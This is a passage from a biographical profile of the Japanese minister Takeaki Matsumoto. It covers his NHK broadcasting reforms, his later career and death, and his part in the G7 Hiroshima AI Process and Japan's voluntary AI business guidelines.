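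Matsumoto gave this account himself at a welcoming ceremony, and he included no figures for how quickly the help arrived. He also did not mention that emergency roaming between mobile operators, which he had promoted at the start of 2023, was not yet available when the earthquake struck. People whose network had failed could not simply switch to another company's.

He built the speech around two Japanese words, both pronounced *seitōsei*, for qualities he told the recruits government needed. The first means being right or justified, which officials had to provide by designing fair, effective and efficient policies that took account of past experience and future consequences. The second means legitimacy, which politicians had to provide because in a democracy it comes from elections. Officials and politicians therefore had to work together, he said.

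Under Matsumoto's formula, politicians and officials divide the work and cooperate, which suits a man who had spent so long on policy committees. But the formula does not settle what an official should do when a politician wants a different answer. In the case covered by the broadcasting papers, for example, Isozaki had an elected government behind him, while the officials were supposed to know what the law allowed.

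### NHK's move online

Matsumoto's main broadcasting law was about NHK. Households with a television must pay NHK a fee, which gives it a large income without advertising. But younger people increasingly watch video on their phones, and many have no television. Until 2024, NHK's internet service was an optional supplement to its broadcasts.

Matsumoto had raised the question in his first New Year message, when he said the ministry was studying how NHK should use the internet. In his formal opinion on NHK's budget for fiscal 2023, he welcomed a plan to cut the fee by 10 percent from October, even though it would leave NHK with a deficit of ¥28 billion, which it would cover from its reserves. He also told NHK to keep reviewing its size, reduce costs and soon bring its spending into line with its income.

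The newspapers were much more worried about NHK's growth online. Their trade association, the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association (日本新聞協会), set out its objections in *NHK2023年度予算・事業計画案に対する見解* (2023). NHK planned to spend a record ¥19.7 billion on its internet work that year, just under its own limit of ¥20 billion. The association argued that a broadcaster with a huge guaranteed income could drive private news organisations out of the market, and that democracy needed those organisations. It wanted NHK to restrain its online work and redefine the extra online material that was meant to help people understand its programmes.

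The newspapers had a commercial interest in this argument, but it was reasonable. A newspaper that charges for articles will find it difficult to compete with free articles funded by a compulsory fee. But if NHK stayed mainly on television, it would gradually lose the people it was supposed to serve. Takao Fujioka questioned the government about the bill on behalf of the Constitutional Democratic Party on 9 April 2024. He accepted that television was at a turning point after 70 years, as young people in particular watched less of it, and asked the government to explain why NHK's internet service should become compulsory. He also asked why Kishida had escaped punishment in the LDP's funding scandal.

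The Diet passed the law during that session. It made distributing programmes and related information online one of NHK's essential duties, so that people without a television could rely on receiving them. Iwatsubo and Sumida (2024) explain in *Act to Partially Amend the Broadcasting Act* that the law also strengthened NHK's obligation to cooperate with commercial broadcasters.

The newspapers had wanted NHK to limit its internet work. The law made that work permanent, but NHK's written material now had to relate to its programmes, which gave it less room to run a general news site. The new service started in October 2025, a year after Matsumoto had left the ministry. People without a television pay the fee only if they sign up to use the service, so they do not owe it just for owning a smartphone.

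### Last election, retirement and death

Kishida decided in August 2024 not to seek another term as leader of the LDP, which had lost a great deal of support over the funding scandal. Shigeru Ishiba succeeded him and formed a new cabinet on 1 October, with Seiichiro Murakami replacing Matsumoto as minister for internal affairs. Matsumoto's second term had lasted 292 days, four fewer than his first.

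Ishiba called a general election for 27 October, and the governing coalition lost its majority in the House of Representatives. Matsumoto held Himeji and won his ninth term. He had now kept the district through the DPJ's worst defeat, in 2012, when he belonged to that party, and through one of the LDP's heaviest as an LDP member.

Matsumoto's health was failing, and when Takaichi, by then prime minister, dissolved the House in January 2026, he did not stand in the February election. Motoyasu Yamada succeeded him in Himeji. Matsumoto died in a Tokyo hospital on 27 July 2026, aged 67. According to Jiji Press, his office announced three days later that the cause was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles.

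## What did he do and say about artificial intelligence?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nine days after Matsumoto became minister. A month later Japan took over the presidency of the G7 and had to organise the group's first talks on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. Matsumoto's ministry (MIC) led these talks. He was out of office for the last three months of them and returned eight days after the G7 leaders had approved the results.

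### Bargaining in Takasaki

The G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki, north-west of Tokyo, on 29 and 30 April 2023. Matsumoto represented Japan with Yasutoshi Nishimura, the economy minister, and Taro Kono, the digital minister. The agenda covered data flows, networks and competition as well as AI, but according to someone who attended, every minister talked about AI.

Their governments differed on AI regulation. The EU was drafting a binding AI law, and Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT over its collection of personal data, while Japan and the United States were wary of regulation. The Yomiuri's account of the bargaining, carried by Asia News Network (2023), relies on unnamed sources and on drafts the newspaper obtained in mid-April. Under those drafts, the G7 countries would aim for consistent AI rules. The negotiators also considered calling for AI models to be assessed under common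 standards. Europe resisted strongly, apparently because it feared that Japan and the United States would use a common approach to hold back its stricter rules. The final declaration left out the call for common standards.

The EU wanted to treat talks between governments on AI rules as a "long-term goal". Japan secured the word "interoperability" in the declaration.

The word "interoperability" comes from engineering, where it describes equipment from different makers that works together. In law, it means that each country keeps its own rules but makes them compatible with those of other countries. A company might, for example, assess a system's risks once and use the results in several countries. The G7 members could all agree to interoperability, partly because it committed them to little. Identical rules would have given companies more certainty, but the members disagreed about how strict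 the rules should be.

The idea may not have been Matsumoto's, since the Yomiuri credits Japan with the word without naming a minister, and three Japanese ministries shared the work. But he certainly adopted it, and over the next fifteen months he used the word in seven of his eight statements to the government's advisory panel on AI.

After the meeting he told reporters that it was "urgent to discuss generative AI, which is developing rapidly". The Spokesman-Review's *G-7 digital ministers pledge to promote safe, ‘responsible AI’* also quotes him as saying that the ministers wanted to encourage people to develop and deploy AI while recognising "the need to establish appropriate rules". Both remarks would probably have been uncontroversial at the meeting. The meeting's most practical result was an agreement to set up a G7 forum on generative AI.

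### The Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 leaders made that agreement an order at their Hiroshima summit on 20 May, telling their ministers to set up a working group and discuss generative AI by the end of the year. The group would cooperate with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body of governments and experts. MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting* (2023) quotes the order, which suggested topics including copyright, transparency and disinformation.

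| Date | Step | Minister at MIC |
|---|---|---|
| 29–30 April 2023 | Digital ministers meet in Takasaki | Matsumoto |
| 20 May 2023 | Leaders order the Hiroshima AI Process | Matsumoto |
| 7 September 2023 | Ministers outline principles for AI developers | Matsumoto |
| 9 October 2023 | G7 agrees in principle on the full list | Junji Suzuki |
| 30 October 2023 | Leaders publish the principles and a voluntary code | Suzuki |
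| 1 December 2023 | Ministers adopt the complete framework | Suzuki |
| 6 December 2023 | Leaders approve it | Suzuki |
| 19 April 2024 | Japan publishes its AI guidelines for business | Matsumoto |
| 2 May 2024 | Kishida announces the Friends Group | Matsumoto |

At home, Kishida's government had just created the AI Strategy Council, an expert panel led by Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. Ministers attended and usually opened the meetings with short statements. The published minutes are summaries. Three of Matsumoto's eight statements were written texts that officials handed out to save time. Officials may well have drafted those texts, and perhaps the spoken statements too.

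At the first meeting of the AI Strategy Council on 11 May 2023, Matsumoto said that any new technology must be developed with support, encouraged in use, and appropriately regulated, according to the Cabinet Office's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). Two weeks later he said that it was important, but not simple, to manage the risks of generative AI while promoting it. He also argued that Japan needed its own basic AI research, because a country that did not understand the technology could fall behind in other industries, according to the Cabinet Office's *第2回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). A research institute under his ministry had long worked on machine translation and held large amounts of Japanese text. He wanted Japanese developers to be able to train their models on that text.

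According to the Cabinet Office's *第3回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), he said in June that he liked to start with a new technology by trying it. His ministry would test AI on tasks that involved nothing confidential, such as writing up the minutes of public meetings. The same document says that Japan prepared the G7 talks by presenting the council's summary of the main issues as a basis for discussion at the working group's first meeting, on 30 May. Japan then sent the other members a questionnaire about their views.

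By August the G7 had agreed on a timetable, which Matsumoto presented to the council. Takaichi, also the minister for science and technology policy, described the process as centred on the minister for internal affairs (Cabinet Office, *第4回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨*, 2023).

Matsumoto chaired the ministers' video meeting on 7 September (Cabinet Office, *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要*, 2023). In their statement, the ministers drew on an OECD report to identify their main concerns: lack of transparency, disinformation, violations of intellectual property and privacy, unfairness, and threats to security and safety (G7, 2023). They promised a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and listed ten principles it could build on. Under these principles, developers would take safety measures before releasing a system and look for weaknesses afterwards. They would also publish their models' capabilities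 and limits, guard against hackers and disloyal insiders, and develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated content.

The ministers planned joint research into how well current technology could detect AI-generated disinformation, including disinformation spread by foreign governments. They also agreed that each country could apply the principles through laws, voluntary commitments or both. This interoperability meant the EU could write into law what Japan preferred to put in guidelines.

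The meeting lasted only an hour, and officials had negotiated the ten principles beforehand. Hideki Murai, the prime minister's adviser in charge of AI strategy, told the council the next day that the outline was based on a Japanese proposal. Matsumoto, who left office five days later, said it was significant that the ministers had agreed on such detailed items. He thought that countries with a shared belief in freedom, democracy and human rights should lead on these rules and then persuade others to adopt them, according to the Cabinet Office's *第5回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023).

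Suzuki represented Japan on 9 October, when the G7 agreed in principle on eleven items during a UN internet conference in Kyoto (Asia News Network, *G7 reaches basic agreement on generative AI development guidelines*, 2023). The leaders published them as guiding principles on 30 October, together with the voluntary code. On 1 December, Suzuki chaired the meeting that combined the OECD report, the principles, the code and plans for joint projects into one framework (MIC, *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting*, 2023). The ministers also extended the principles to everyone who provides or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth on responsible use and digital literacy (G7, 2023).

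The first ten October principles cover the same subjects as the September list, in the same order. The eleventh, on personal data and intellectual property, covers matters the September statement had left for further discussion. Some of the wording became stronger. For example, developers now had to look for risks throughout development as well as before release, and to work towards reporting incidents. Most of the code's content was therefore already written when Matsumoto left, but agreement on the final text came under Suzuki.

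### The business guidelines and the Friends Group

On 21 December 2023, a week after his return, Matsumoto and the new economy minister, Ken Saito, presented draft AI guidelines for business to the council (Cabinet Office's *第７回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023)). The guidelines were Japan's domestic version of what the G7 had agreed.

The guidelines were not a new idea of Matsumoto's. According to MIC's *AI事業者ガイドライン案 概要* (2024), they merged and updated three older sets: the ministry's 2017 guidelines for AI development, its 2019 guidelines for AI use, and the economy ministry's 2022 guidelines on governance. Takaichi had publicly called for a merger in June 2023, when the two ministries were already working on a common text.

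The guidelines apply to any organisation that uses AI in its work, including public bodies, but not to people who use it privately. MIC and METI's summary, *AI事業者ガイドライン案 概要* (2023), divides these organisations into developers, providers and business users. All three follow common principles, and each has its own chapter. Developers of advanced systems should also follow the Hiroshima code. A much longer annex gives examples and practical methods, and there is a checklist. Because the detail is in the annex, the ministries can update it without rewriting the main text.

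Matsumoto shared responsibility for the guidelines, first with Nishimura and then with Saito. There is little sign of what he changed in them. In September 2023 he told the council that the drafters would consider how the wording would sound in English. This was a small but sensible point, since he wanted foreign governments to compare their rules with Japan's.

The ministries published the first full version on 19 April 2024. On 2 May, at the OECD's annual ministerial meeting in Paris, Kishida announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which started with 49 countries and regions that support the process, many of them outside the G7. Matsumoto attended and told the council that he had personally felt considerable appreciation and support. He also said that Japan had led the revision of the OECD's AI principles at the meeting, according to the Cabinet Office's *第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024).

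By August the group had 53 members, and Matsumoto promised to approach more governments. Its growth shows that the principles were widely acceptable, but joining was easy because members took on no legal duties.

### The risks he named

Matsumoto discussed false information more than any other danger of AI. In May 2024 he told the council that his ministry was preparing measures against AI-generated falsehoods online, possibly including new legal rules, and had to balance them against freedom of expression. In August he pointed to the law on harmful posts that the Diet had just passed, which requires large online platforms to handle removal requests faster and to be open about how they do so. He expected the law to help against AI-generated falsehoods too, and said he would, if necessary, ask platforms to follow it before it took effect (Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回） 合同会議 議事要旨*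 (2024)).

This was the only binding law he mentioned to the council as a remedy for a danger from AI, and it applied to the companies that spread content, not to those that built the AI. His choice of subject partly reflects how the government divided the work, since the education ministry handled copyright and another minister handled cybersecurity.

Matsumoto did not mention the danger of losing control of AI in any of his eight statements to the council. He may have spoken of it elsewhere, since these were short speeches about current policy, and ministers also answer questions at press conferences and in the Diet. His successor, Seiichiro Murakami, spoke of the danger in September 2025, but that was a year after Matsumoto had left office, and AI systems had become much more capable by then.

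MIC's 2024 white paper, written while Matsumoto was minister, mentions expectations that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cope with many different situations, will arrive in the near future. It also mentions a prediction that AI will surpass humans by 2045 or earlier. The paper is an official survey of the industry, so it is not evidence of what he personally believed.

Elsewhere, Matsumoto's views are harder to separate from his ministry's. In 2024 he twice told the council that the government had to look at AI from both sides, expanding opportunities and limiting risks. The foreword to the white paper, MIC's *令和 6 年版 情報通信白書の公表にあたって* (2024), contains nearly the same phrase, which could have been his own or his officials' standard one. As far as these statements show, his views on AI were close to his ministry's, and he seems to have been comfortable with that.

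### Rules without penalties

Members of the council gave several good reasons for relying on guidelines. One pointed out that they are easier to update than laws, which matters when the technology changes every few months. Another said that many people in creative industries wanted to use AI but feared public attacks if they did, and that official guidance would give them something to cite in their defense. In August 2024 a member warned that if Japan's rules were stricter than America's, companies would lose a reason to develop AI in Japan.

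An obvious objection to the international code of conduct and the business guidelines is that they are voluntary. The day after Matsumoto chaired the September 2023 meeting, one member of the council asked who would check that developers followed a code of conduct. Another expected the debate to turn to what the state should do when a company failed in its duties. In December, Kishida accepted that the government needed to consider how to ensure compliance with the business guidelines. By then, the G7 ministers had promised tools for monitoring the international code.

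A member who had explained the guidelines to foreign companies told the August 2024 meeting that once the companies heard there was no penalty, their attention turned to another subject. The member said the major companies did comply, and still thought Japan should be cautious about new laws for the time being. But the member also thought the government might need legal powers to obtain information from developers, and that companies that made an effort should get some reward, such as certification or subsidies, because otherwise they would bear costs that their competitors avoided.

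Matsumoto's case for interoperability is not an answer to this objection, because rules can be compatible whether or not they are binding. The EU, for example, took part in the Hiroshima process while passing a law with heavy fines. The term "interoperability" was also vague, and in August 2023 a member of the council had suggested research into what it meant in the Hiroshima process. Matsumoto could, however, reasonably claim that voluntary principles had brought in more than fifty governments within months, which a treaty with penalties would almost certainly not have done.

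He told the August 2024 meeting that his ministry would consider further measures, including legal ones, in light of the experts' discussions. He left office two months later. The Diet passed Japan's first general AI law in May 2025. It lets the government investigate problems and advise companies, but it includes no fines.

The Hiroshima AI Process has remained voluntary. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting system in which companies publish their own accounts of how they apply the code. That month officials from about 40 countries and regions attended the Friends Group's first in-person meeting, in Tokyo, where they also launched a supporting network for companies and international organisations, according to MIC's March 2025 summary. The group met in person again on 15 and 16 March 2026 (MIC, *広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ第2回対面会合(令和8年3月15日・16日)*, 2026). Ten days earlier, the economy ministry's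 panel on the business guidelines had discussed another update. AI agents can keep working without human involvement, and the panel's members asked for advice on how to confine them to a secure environment and how to divide responsibility between them and people, among other things.
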